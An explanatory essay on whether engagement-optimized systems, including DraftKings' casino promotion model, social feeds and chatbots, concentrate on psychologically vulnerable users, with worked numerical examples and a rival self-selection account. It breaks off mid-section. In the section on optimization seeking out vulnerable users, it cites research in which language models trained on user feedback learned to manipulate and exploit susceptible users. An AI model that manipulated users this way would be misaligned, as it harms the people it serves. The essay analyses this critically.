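# Engagement optimization and psychologically vulnerable users

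## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Engagement optimization is the practice of automatically adjusting a product to increase a measure of use or spending, such as minutes watched or money deposited. Betting companies do it when they decide who gets a bonus, and social media platforms do it when they decide which post comes next. Critics argue that the effort concentrates on people with addictions, eating disorders, anxiety or severe loneliness, because those users give the most engagement in return. Companies reply that such people are a small minority, or that they use the product heavily for reasons of their own.

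### The DraftKings dispute

DraftKings, a Boston company, runs one of the largest betting apps in the United States. It became the subject of this argument in September 2026, when *The New York Times* published an investigation of its marketing. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes the newspaper's account of a machine-learning model for the company's online casino. Data scientists trained the model on past betting records, and an analyst named Jayden Butts, who has since left, tested it on real customers. Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity", the economists' word for how strongly behaviour responds to a change in price. Butts described the question behind the score as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?"

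Eleven days after the investigation appeared, a customer filed a proposed class action, *Vest v. DraftKings*, which relies heavily on the same reporting. Its allegations are unproven. Levine (2026) summarizes the complaint in *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions*. The complaint alleges that the model used dozens of data points per customer, including how often the person played, the daily account balance and the usual loss as a share of the amount wagered. It also used a separate model's estimate of how likely the customer was to stop gambling. A higher score meant a larger expected loss for each promotion. According to the complaint, DraftKings marked customers with below-average scores for fewer incentives and sent the others extra emails, texts and offers.

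Another team at the company had worked on a model to predict which customers would develop a gambling problem. One of its members, Jake Shannin, told the *Times* that even simple rules could do better than guessing. The team was due to present its work to company officials in early 2025, but the meeting was called off on the day, and the project went no further. Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, said company leaders thought the predictive approach was not "evidence-based" and the existing system was better.

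In November DraftKings answered questions from three Democratic members of Congress. *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the company denied targeting likely losers but withheld its loss and revenue figures. *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply* (Mitic, 2026) reports that the company also denied targeting problem gamblers through its VIP scheme, which gives high-spending customers bonuses and personal account managers.

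People who are likely to lose money gambling are not necessarily problem gamblers. Casino games favour the house, so nearly everyone who plays them for long enough loses, and most of those players have no disorder. The lawsuit conflates the two groups. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* summarises it as accusing DraftKings of using AI to find "vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose". The complaint describes the elasticity score as an estimate of losses per promotion, which is not a measure of addiction. People with a gambling disorder may well be overrepresented among high scorers, but testing this would require measuring the disorder separately and comparing high scorers with other customers. Neither side has published such a comparison.

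### How an engagement-optimized system works

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants a ban on all advertising that companies personalize from behavioural data. In *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising*, written for the group, Nishar (2026) treats the casino model as one more example of such advertising. Defending the company, Kalani made much the same point to the *Times*, saying that its tools were no different from those other companies use to attract customers. The critic and the company therefore roughly agree that the system works by ordinary means. It operates as a loop.

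The loop begins when a company picks an objective it can measure quickly and cheaply, such as a customer's net losses over the next thirty days or the minutes a viewer spends in an app. Anything the company does not measure, such as debt, lost sleep or distress, has no direct effect on the rest of the loop.

Next, the model takes each user's record, *x*, and computes *r(x, a)*, its estimate of the objective's value under each action, *a*, that the system could take. In a betting app, the actions might be offering a free bet, sending a text message or doing nothing. In a feed, each action is showing one of the candidate posts.

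The system then picks the action with the highest predicted value, after subtracting what the action costs. For a promotion, the quantity that matters is the uplift, the extra revenue the promotion causes in that particular user:

*uplift(x) = r(x, offer) − r(x, no offer)*

A customer who would have deposited $500 anyway has an uplift of zero, however valuable that customer is. DraftKings' elasticity score appears to estimate uplift, since it concerned customers' response to promotions and not just their spending. Estimating uplift well requires experiments in which the company randomly withholds an offer from some users and compares them with similar users who received it. According to the complaint, the *Times* reviewed betting records from experiments that DraftKings ran on its customers.

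Finally, the system adds the user's response to the training data, and engineers retrain the model. If a user tends to return after 1 a.m. notifications, the system will send that user more of them, and it will send fewer to a user who ignores them. This can happen without anyone writing a rule about late nights or knowing that the pattern exists.

Chatbot developers usually train a single model on the reactions of many users, so the model adapts to an individual within the conversation. It does this based on what the person has told it and how it has learned to respond to people who write in a similar way.

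Retraining also makes the evidence harder to interpret. After a year of personalized offers, a customer's betting history is partly a product of those offers. If a heavy gambler ranks near the top, an analyst cannot tell from the log alone whether that customer would have gambled as heavily without them.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user here means a person whose condition makes a given product more likely to harm them. Vulnerability therefore depends on both the person and the product. For example, an eating disorder is a reason for concern about a feed full of diet videos, but much less so about a poker app.

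Researchers usually measure such conditions with questionnaires. A standard one for gambling is the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which the Canadian researchers Jackie Ferris and Harold Wynne published in 2001. It has nine questions about the past twelve months, including whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose, gone back another day to win back losses, borrowed money to gamble, or felt guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), for a total between 0 and 27. A total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling, 3 to 7 as moderate risk, and 1 or 2 as low risk. An answer of "sometimes" scores 1, so eight of them are enough to reach the top band. The index is a screening tool for identifying people who probably have a problem, and a diagnosis still requires a clinical assessment.

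Many studies measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its current long version has 20 items about matters such as lacking companionship or feeling left out, each scored from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. There is no generally accepted score above which a person counts as lonely, so the percentage of "lonely users" in a study depends on the cut-off the researchers chose.

Companies seldom have questionnaire scores for their customers, but they do have logs, so they and many outside researchers rely on markers, meaning observable signs of vulnerability. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Casinos Cut Down on Problem Gambling?* summarizes an earlier *Times* article about Mindway AI, a company that grew out of research at Aarhus University in Denmark and sells software for predicting problem gambling. Its system uses 14 signs of risk, including money spent, time played, changes in the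 time of day a person plays, and cancelled withdrawals, where a player asks to cash out and then takes the request back. Casino staff mostly watched money spent and time played. Mindway's chief executive, Rasmus Kjærgaard, said that no single sign identifies a problem gambler.

Money and time spent gambling are the easiest measures to get and the easiest to misread. The nine questions in the Problem Gambling Severity Index cover consequences and loss of control, not sums of money or numbers of hours. A rich enthusiast can bet thousands a month and score 0, while someone on a low wage can reach 8 with stakes that are tiny by a casino's standards. High use accompanies vulnerability often enough to be worth recording, but a system that selects people by spending is not directly selecting them for vulnerability. The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling Betting Apps Kept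 Her Hooked* (2025) reports that American betting companies select by spending when they assign personal hosts to customers according to how much they wager.

Even a more specific marker, such as loss chasing, can mislead. In *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, Pearson and Alcantara (2026) describe how Pearson, a reporter at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, imitated a compulsive gambler on the DraftKings app. He lost $1,800 in one night by chasing his losses, which means placing bigger bets to win back what he had lost. The next day DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme, so loss chasing evidently did not rule him out. But Pearson was acting, so he showed the marker without having the condition, and the invitation may have followed from the size of his bets alone. A single account also cannot show whether people who chase losses receive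 such invitations more often than other customers.

### The concentration ratio

The concentration ratio is the share of vulnerable people among those a system singles out, divided by their share among all its users. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, of whom 200 are vulnerable, and its system singles out 500 users for extra promotions.

| | Singled out | Not singled out | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
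| Vulnerable | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Not vulnerable | 450 | 9,350 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Vulnerable people make up 2% of all users (200 of 10,000) and 10% of those who receive the promotions (50 of 500). The ratio is 10 divided by 2, or 5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the system picks vulnerable users no more often than chance would.

The company and a critic could both quote this table truthfully. The company could say that 90% of the people it pursues have no disorder, and that it leaves three-quarters of its vulnerable customers alone. A critic could say that a vulnerable customer has a 25% chance of being selected, compared with less than 5% for anyone else.

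The ratio compares the selected users with the other users of the same app, not with the general population. If problem gamblers are more likely than other adults to open a betting account, that raises the 2% but does not by itself raise the ratio.

Poor measurement can make the ratio look too low or too high. Suppose a researcher uses a marker that identifies 80% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 650 of the 10,000 users, 160 of them correctly. If its errors are unrelated to whom the system selects, it flags about 62 of the 500 selected users. The measured ratio is then 12.5% divided by 6.5%, or about 1.9, although the true ratio is 5. The opposite error arises when the marker overlaps with the selection rule. If a researcher counts heavy spenders as vulnerable, and the company sends its promotions to heavy spenders, the ratio will be large even if none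 of them has a disorder.

### Three ways to arrive at the same number

Suppose the 5 is accurate. It could come from deliberate targeting, in which managers know or suspect that customers who chase losses are in trouble and tell the marketing team to pursue them. Fifty of the 500 people on the resulting list have a gambling disorder.

The same result could equally have come from learned targeting, in which an optimizer comes to treat vulnerable users differently because doing so raises its measured objective, though nobody asked for it. In this case, the managers asked only for more revenue per promotion. The model learned that certain patterns of play predict a strong response to a bonus. People with a gambling disorder show those patterns more often, so the list again contains fifty of them.

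The cause could instead be self-selection, meaning that vulnerable people use a product more, or choose particular content, for reasons of their own. In this version, the company has no model and rewards its 500 biggest spenders. People with a gambling disorder spend more than others, and would have done so without any encouragement, so fifty of them are among the 500.

Separating these causes requires evidence that isn't in the table. Internal messages and testimony can provide evidence of whether targeting was deliberate. To test for learned targeting, researchers can compare users who spend the same amount but differ in vulnerability. If the system still favours the vulnerable users, spending alone cannot be the reason. If self-selection is the cause, the difference in use should persist among people who receive no personalized treatment.

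The causes can also combine, as the DraftKings allegations suggest. Two former employees told the *Times* that they had warned that targeting projects like the one Butts worked on could exploit problem gamblers, and that they were told not to add protections. If their account is right, a pattern that began as learned targeting or self-selection continued after people at the company had reason to suspect it. That comes close to deliberate targeting, even if nobody set out to find problem gamblers.

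Under all three causes, harm must be assessed separately, because the ratio measures only whom a system selects, not what happens to them afterwards. If the app had contacted the same 500 people to offer them a deposit limit, a ratio of 5 would count in its favour. With promotions, the case for harm depends on what the selected customers would have lost, and how they would have fared, without the offers. Kalani's defence is that customers who bet within their means are paying for entertainment, which is probably true of many of them. It is much harder to maintain for someone whose score on the Problem Gambling Severity Index reflects bets they could not afford. A ratio of 1 does not rule out harm either, since a bonus sent to all 10,000 users may matter little to 9,800 of them and ruin some of the other 200.

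## The view that optimization seeks out vulnerable users

Several groups of researchers and critics hold, for different reasons, that a system built to raise engagement or revenue will end up concentrating on vulnerable users, whether or not anyone at the company wants that.

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue from how training works. A training algorithm scores a system's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score comes from users, a system can raise it by serving them well or by exploiting their weaknesses, and the algorithm does not distinguish between the two. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such systems are "inherently incentivized to influence the source of that signal by any means possible". In their training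 experiment, the system learned to exploit users' weaknesses even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible.

Economists who study self-control observe that many people misjudge how they will behave later, and that a company can earn more from them than from customers who predict their own behavior correctly. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) argue that firms have an incentive to identify the people who misjudge themselves, and can do so with the data they now collect.

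Some critics apply the argument to particular products and harms. *First, do no harm* (2026), a proposal for safer media recommendations, objects that ranking by the probability of a click treats all engaging content as suitable. A person with suicidal thoughts may keep clicking on hopeless material, and each click brings more of it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) applies similar reasoning to chatbots that people use for mental health support. Some of the features that encourage attachment, such as warmth and human-like cues, are deliberate choices. The paper argues that their effects on vulnerable people are predictable, whether or not the design is deliberate. Two former DraftKings employees gave much the same warning about the gambling company's targeting projects.

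### The rule for a profitable promotion

The argument is easiest to check for a promotion that costs money. A company that wants to maximize profit should send the promotion to a user with features *x* when

*τ(x) > c*

Here *c* is the cost of the promotion and *τ(x)* is the average uplift among users with those features. *Policy-Aware Sampling* (Chen, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) illustrates the rule with a $2 coupon, which should go only to customers who will spend more than $2 extra because of it.

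Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are vulnerable. A promotion costs $10 per person and brings in an extra $8 from each ordinary user and an extra $60 from each vulnerable one.

| Who gets the promotion | Extra revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 users | $9,040 | $10,000 | −$960 |
| The 980 ordinary users | $7,840 | $9,800 | −$1,960 |
| The 20 vulnerable users | $1,200 | $200 | $1,000 |

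The most profitable policy reaches only the vulnerable group. For this to happen, the company's data need only contain features that separate the $60 users from the $8 users, not a field labelled "vulnerable". The concentration ratio is 50, the highest possible when 2% of users are vulnerable. A manager who saw only the profit figures would have no reason to suspect this concentration.

The cost matters as much as the uplift. If the promotion cost $5, the company would earn the most, $4,040, by sending it to everyone. The ratio would fall to 1, although each vulnerable user would still lose the same $60. The rule therefore predicts concentration where a company has to ration something, such as bonuses or account managers' time, and much less of it for emails that cost almost nothing. In a social media feed, the next place on the screen is scarce, and showing one post there means giving up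 the engagement the next-best post would have brought from that user.

### Why vulnerable users might respond more

The example assumes that a vulnerable user is worth $60. Heidhues and Kőszegi give a reason to expect some such difference, using a bank with two types of customer. Both types expect to overdraw their accounts by the same amount, but the "naive" ones overdraw by $2 more than they expected, perhaps because they mistimed some bills, and gain nothing from the extra overdraft. They do not think the account is worth more than other customers do, so the bank cannot charge them a higher monthly fee. It can profit from their mistake only through the overdraft fee.

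A high overdraft fee makes the account less attractive to everyone, which limits how much the bank charges. In the model, its best fee is 2*α* dollars per dollar overdrawn, where *α* is the share of naive customers among those who get the same offer. If a quarter of the customers are naive and the bank cannot tell who they are, it charges everyone 50 cents per dollar overdrawn, and each naive customer loses $1 to unexpected charges. If the bank can tell, it drops the fee to zero for the others and raises it to $2 for the naive, who lose $4 each. The fees are unrealistic, but the direction of the change does not depend on them. Competition does not remove the incentive, because a rival cannot win customers by cutting a charge they do not expect to pay.

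Heidhues and Kőszegi admit that direct evidence of firms doing this is limited. They cite one study in which mortgage lenders aimed advertisements for expensive loans at less sophisticated populations. In another, credit card companies sent less educated borrowers offers with low introductory rates and high late fees. Both studies concern financial knowledge, which differs considerably from addiction.

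*Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) considers consumers who do not realise that using an addictive product now will change how much they want it later. A seller profits most from these consumers by offering what Triviza calls a "bargain then rip-off" contract, which charges a fixed fee and prices the first few units below cost and later units above it. A free bet for a new customer looks much like those first units.

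### When more engagement means less welfare

All of this assumes the company is out for profit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform that aims only to make its users happy can still harm them if it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a considered self looks ahead and weighs up whether the visit is worth the time. Only the considered self's preferences count as the person's welfare. The user sees posts or videos one after another, and four quantities govern the visit:

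- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done with the same time elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after snacks that are hard to stop eating.

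A visit has two phases. At first the considered self is glad to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W*. Then the considered self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Adding the two phases together gives

*items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

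*welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

A user who expects negative welfare does not visit at all. With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed per visit | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe the middle column but not the last one. As it adjusts its content, visits get longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero welfare, no better off than if the platform did not exist. In a second example, where more moreish content is also somewhat more valuable, engagement and welfare at first rise together, but welfare is again zero when engagement reaches its maximum.

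Longer visits can also come with higher welfare. If the platform starts at *p* = 0 and finds content that raises *q* from 0.8 to 0.9, the visit doubles to ten items and welfare doubles to 20. If it instead raises *p* from 0 to 5/6, the visit also doubles to ten items, but welfare halves to 5. The platform cannot distinguish these cases from session length alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. They also identify a way the two can diverge without impulse playing a part, which is when content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

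The model has no vulnerable group, but it is easy to add one by assuming that the same content engages some people's impulsive selves more often than others'. If one user has a *p* of 0.5, another has a *p* of 0.8, and a change to the feed raises both by 0.02, the first user views about 0.08 more items per visit. The second views about 0.56 more, nearly seven times as many, because *p*/(1 − *p*) rises faster as *p* approaches 1. On these assumptions, a platform that tests changes by their effect on viewing gets most of its gains from the people who already find it hardest to stop.

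Welfare never falls below zero in the original model, because users know in advance how hard it will be to leave, and they stay away if the visit isn't worth it. That is a generous assumption about addiction. Kleinberg and colleagues say moreishness leaves out some features of addiction, such as the way past use changes how a person feels with and without the product. If users are naive in Heidhues and Kőszegi's sense, they can do much worse. Someone who expects a *p* of 0.5 but encounters content with a *p* of 0.95 will visit, view 24 items on average and end up with a welfare of −9.

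### Temptation and the alternatives

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at what people choose instead of how long they stay. In their model every item has an enrichment score for each user, which measures what the user really wants from it, and a temptation score, which measures its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest value of

*λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation*

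where *λ* is a personal weight between 0 and 1. The options always include something off the platform, such as studying or going to bed.

A lecture might have an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a prank video an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 9. For someone with a *λ* of 0.7, the lecture scores 6.2 and the prank 4.1. For someone with a *λ* of 0.3, the lecture scores 3.8 and the prank 6.9. A recommender trained on clicks will learn to put the lecture first for the first person and the prank first for the second. It therefore sorts people by their self-control without measuring it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model cannot produce this result because every user in it gets the same stream.

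It also follows that an extra recommendation can do harm, unlike in standard models, where users can ignore items they do not want. Suppose the alternative to the prank video is an evening of exam revision with the same scores as the lecture. Recommending the video makes no difference to the person with a *λ* of 0.7, who revises anyway, but it lowers the other person's enrichment by six points.

The model also partly supports the defenders of engagement optimization. Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items and various outside options. When the platform's content was more tempting and less enriching than the outside options, ranking by clicks drew people away from better alternatives. When the outside options were the worse choice, ranking by clicks did better than recommending the most enriching items, because it kept people on the platform. In their example, a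 person who would otherwise be gambling online won't keep watching an informative video about language models but might watch cat videos, and an hour of those is better than an hour of betting. A very engaging feed could therefore protect someone with a gambling disorder but harm a student who needs to revise.

### How retraining strengthens the effect

No company begins with accurate estimates of *τ(x)*, so its first attempt at targeting will miss many of the most profitable users, but retraining lets it improve. In the promotion example, suppose that the only informative feature at the start is whether a user plays after 1 a.m. Sixteen of the 20 vulnerable users do, as do 49 of the 980 others. The average uplift among these 65 night players is $20.80, which is more than $10, so the company sends all of them the promotion and makes $702.

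It now has their responses to learn from. Suppose 15 of the vulnerable night players and 5 of the others made another deposit within an hour of using the bonus. By comparing them with similar users who got no offer, the company finds that the average uplift is $47 for these 20 people and about $9 for the other 45. The retrained system drops the 45. Profit rises only slightly, to $740, but vulnerable people now make up 75% of those who get the promotion, up from 25%, and the concentration ratio rises from about 12 to 37.5.

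The records also become lopsided. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes how an algorithm that detects a user's preference for one item recommends it more often, so later data mostly concern that item. Similarly, a company that stops sending offers to ordinary users will learn little more about them and is unlikely to notice if it has misjudged them.

Retraining can also reinforce changes in users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did on the platform, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour, which led to a lasting change in engagement. If a run of bonuses got somebody into the habit of playing at night, a betting app could similarly learn from that habit and keep it going after the bonuses ended. In *Estimating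 and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that training a recommender on long-term results directly rewards it for shifting users' preferences towards things that are easier to satisfy.

Such loops already run on a large scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a language model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers improved over 15 rounds in 15 months, with social engagement as a central goal. They also monitored safety, so the optimization had some restraint. That the model raised average engagement is not evidence that the gains came from vulnerable users.

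### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on three assumptions: uplift is higher among vulnerable users, this higher uplift can be predicted from their features, and the objective does not penalize harm. The worked example assumes all three, but they might not all hold for a real product.

**Uplift is higher in the vulnerable group.** This assumption is the most open to doubt, because people with a severe gambling disorder may spend heavily with or without a bonus. If the 20 vulnerable users would have spent the extra $60 anyway, the rule would not select them. A company that rewarded total spending would still favour them, but that would be self-selection, the rival explanation.

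Chen and colleagues observe that the customers who respond most to a promotion are often those whose habits are least stable, such as new customers and infrequent buyers. In gambling, that description could fit someone who is trying to cut down and whose spending has room to rise again, but it also fits many people who bet twice a year and respond to free bets.

Uplift can also disappear if people learn from experience. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that uses data to learn which products are "glossy", meaning that they seem better than they are. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform has little to gain from exploiting it, and consumers benefit from the platform's data. If the gloss lasts, exploiting it is profitable and consumers lose. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the research for the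 Brookings Institution, adds that consumers then do even worse on a platform with more products. The argument that optimization seeks out vulnerable users is therefore stronger for products whose harm builds up slowly or is easy to explain away than for products that people soon regret and then avoid.

**Features reveal the difference.** Even a weak feature can be enough. In the promotion example, a group of users is worth targeting once its average uplift passes $10, which happens when a little under 4% of its members are vulnerable, about twice their share of all users. A feature shared by 80% of vulnerable users and 40% of the others would meet that threshold. But a weak feature produces only weak concentration. Using this feature, the company would send the promotion to 408 people, 16 of them vulnerable, for a ratio just below 2 and a profit of $16.

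Optimization may not concentrate on vulnerable users if they look like everyone else in a company's logs, or if the company has too few experimental results to estimate uplift. Chen and colleagues note that unstable customers are both responsive and hard to predict. They propose experimenting more on the customers whose misclassification would cost the company most, and in their tests this matched the results of standard methods with up to 97% fewer participants. If vulnerable customers are among those with large and erratic responses, a company that adopted the method would enrol more of them in its experiments, and so concentrate on them before any campaign began.

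**Harm carries no cost in the objective.** Some harm does cost companies money. Suppose a vulnerable customer would be worth $1,000 over the coming years, and the bonus raises the chance that this person quits for good by six percentage points. The expected loss of $60 exceeds the $50 profit on the promotion. A company that measures only the next thirty days would miss this loss, but one that looked further ahead would not send the offer. *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization* (Zhao and Harinen, 2019), written when both worked at Uber, allows for such costs in *c*, such as the risk that an irrelevant notification makes a user unsubscribe.

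That protects people only from harm that drives them away. A customer who loses the rent money and keeps playing adds nothing to *c*. A longer horizon can also make matters worse, if Carroll and colleagues are right that it rewards a system for changing what people want.

Developers can include well-being in the objective. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a dialogue system trained on a mixture of long-term outcomes, including signs of therapeutic progress, so that keeping users is not enough to earn a high score. The researchers would have stopped their experiment if distress or complaints had risen. They acknowledge that the same method would work with engagement as the only objective.

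In the promotion example, charging more than $50 for each vulnerable user who receives the offer, through a fine or a penalty in the objective, would make targeting them unprofitable. But someone would have to know which users were vulnerable to apply the charge, and the company never needed to know that to profit from them.

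## The view that vulnerable users select themselves

The rival explanation is self-selection. On this view the concentration is real, but it comes from the users' circumstances and not from the optimizer.

### Unequal use without targeting

Most markets depend heavily on a minority of customers. In packaged groceries, the heaviest fifth of a brand's buyers usually account for between half and three-quarters of its sales over a year or more. In one set of purchase records, the heaviest fifth of ketchup buyers accounted for about a third of sales in a month and half in a year, even though ketchup isn't personalized. A betting company that depends on a few heavy customers has therefore not necessarily pursued them.

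Some conditions also give people reasons to use a product more. A lonely person may have more free time, and so spend more of it with a chatbot even if the chatbot treats everyone identically. Someone with an eating disorder may search for diet videos. Meta's researchers raised this possibility about their own study of Instagram. Others with eating disorders search for people who have recovered, and a feed that hid those posts would withhold something they want.

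Suppose an app has no personalization, so every user sees the same posts in the same order and gets the same notifications. It has 980 ordinary users, who each spend an hour a week on it, and 20 vulnerable users, who each spend ten hours.

| | Users | Hours each | Total hours | Share of users | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 1 | 980 | 98% | 83% |
| Vulnerable | 20 | 10 | 200 | 2% | 17% |
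| All | 1,000 | | 1,180 | 100% | 100% |

Vulnerable people are 2% of the users and account for about 17% of the hours. If the app shows one advertisement an hour, they see about 17% of the advertisements. If the company sends a gift to its 20 heaviest users, all 20 recipients are vulnerable and the concentration ratio is 50. The promotion that went only to customers with a high uplift produced the same ratio, but the gift may not change anyone's behaviour.

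The example does not entirely clear the company, because heavy users also have more influence on what it builds. Suppose its designers test two layouts and keep the one that adds more hours. One lengthens ordinary users' visits by 1%, which adds 9.8 hours. The other lengthens only the vulnerable users' visits, by 5%, which adds 10 hours. The designers give everyone the second layout, so the app still treats all its users alike, but they chose that layout because of its effect on the 20 people who already spent the most time there.

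### VIP schemes as loyalty programmes

Betting companies defend their VIP schemes as the kind of reward that airlines and hotels give regular customers. The fullest recent statement comes from FanDuel, another large American operator. Three members of Congress had questioned the company after one of its VIP managers sent a customer with a gambling addiction a personal video from the baseball player Bryce Harper. FanDuel's *Response to Senator Blumenthal and Representatives Foushee and Tonko's Request for Information* (2026) describes the scheme as "a higher level of customer service, not a different set of rules". It adds that account managers' salaries do not depend on how much their customers bet, and that staff review each person's history before inviting them, including any notes about risky gambling and, for former members, why they left.

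FanDuel also says that one aim is to keep these customers from moving to competitors. If a bonus persuades someone to place $1,000 of bets with FanDuel that would otherwise have gone to a rival, the company's uplift is $1,000 but the customer gambles no more than before. A single company's records would look the same if the bonus had created $1,000 of new betting.

British operators made similar arguments when their regulator proposed stricter rules for high-spending customers. The Gambling Commission's *Changes to the licence conditions and codes of practice* (2020) summarizes 81 responses, 38 of them from licence holders. Some respondents called rewards and better service a normal part of what businesses offer. Some also wanted customers who failed the new checks to retain their VIP status so that staff would keep monitoring them closely. FanDuel similarly claims that conversations with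 account managers reveal signs of trouble that the company might otherwise miss.

If that is right, some vulnerable customers are safer inside a VIP scheme than outside it. But the protection comes from the monitoring, and a company can monitor people without giving them bonuses. In one example from the British responses, a wealthy customer who had once signed up to a self-exclusion scheme, which blocks a person from gambling, would keep an account manager but get no personal bonus offers. The Gambling Commission also doubted that companies would act on what they saw, because the customers most at risk were worth so much to them. It had repeatedly found VIP schemes linked to harm.

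Vulnerable users could benefit in other ways. Some respondents warned that intrusive checks would drive gamblers to unlicensed sites, where they would have less protection. Anwar and colleagues' model allows for a similar benefit from social media, since a person who would otherwise be betting is better off watching cat videos. Companion apps might comfort people who have nobody else to talk to, and researchers have tested this in trials. Each argument depends on what the person would have done instead, which cannot be determined from heavy use alone.

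### The argument from autonomy

Another defence is that adults are entitled to spend their time and money in ways that other people consider unwise. A company that refused offers to anyone it thought fragile would be deciding for them, often on a guess. FanDuel's lawyers made a legal version of this argument in a Philadelphia court in July 2026. Terry Thompson, the customer who received the Harper video, had sued along with another bettor after losing nearly $1.8 million. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FanDuel and DraftKings seek dismissal of lawsuit* (2026), the lawyers argued that companies have "no duty of care to protect customers from their own lawful wagering", even if a customer says the betting was compulsive.

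An English case concerned whether a problem gambler can consent to marketing. The man, known in court as RTM, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data and the promotions it sent him between 2017 and 2019. The trial judge held that his condition had impaired his autonomy too much for his consent to count. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). It held that a company must prove that the customer clearly indicated agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company does not have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's individual vulnerability is irrelevant to whether the consent was valid. The judges sent the case back to the High Court, so it is not yet finally decided.

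These legal arguments concern what a company owes its customers and do not settle why vulnerable people gamble so much. Whether users selected themselves or were targeted by a company also does not establish whether they chose freely. A person can come to a betting app without any encouragement and still be unable to stop when they want to, while a customer whom a company deliberately pursued may fully understand the offer and enjoy accepting it.

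The autonomy argument also limits what companies may do, because a decision to stop gambling deserves as much respect as a decision to start. Members of Congress asked FanDuel how many VIP customers had tried to cut back or close their accounts and been offered perks instead. They also asked whether it sends VIP promotions to people who are on a losing streak or seem to be cutting back. Legal Sports Report's *FanDuel Answers Some Of The Questions Posed By Congress* lists both among the five questions the company did not address.

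Sarah Ramanauskas, a consultant to betting companies, thinks customers should decide whether to be VIPs. In the Racing Post's *Being a VIP should be decided by customers*, she argues that operators should be able to reward loyalty like any other business. But when she was a researcher at the betting company Betfair, many customers told her they were uncomfortable with VIP status, partly because it drew attention to how much they gambled. If most VIPs would decline the status when asked, it is hard to defend comparing VIP schemes to an airline's loyalty programme.

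### The amplification paradox

The best-developed evidence for self-selection comes from research on political videos. Studies of real people's browsing found that YouTube's recommendations were not the main route to partisan or conspiratorial videos. People often reached them from other websites, and long sessions of recommended videos did not become more extreme. Recommendations did lead to more partisan or conspiratorial material in sock-puppet audits, which use artificial accounts to record what YouTube shows them, when those accounts were scripted to follow recommendations blindly.

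*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to show how both findings can be true. The simulation has 600 users and 600 items, divided among five topics from far left to far right. The extreme topics are niche, with a high value for a few users and very little for everyone else. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to a person's and uses what they consumed to choose 20 items that person has not yet seen.

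In the first simulation, users pick from the 20 items at random, as a blind audit account would. Wherever they start, they see more and more far-left and far-right items. For those who start with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the drift is real but modest.

In the second simulation, users are likelier to pick the items they value more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the results with what each person would consume by choosing from the whole catalogue with no recommender:

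*expected share of a topic = value of that topic's items to the user ÷ value of all items to the user*

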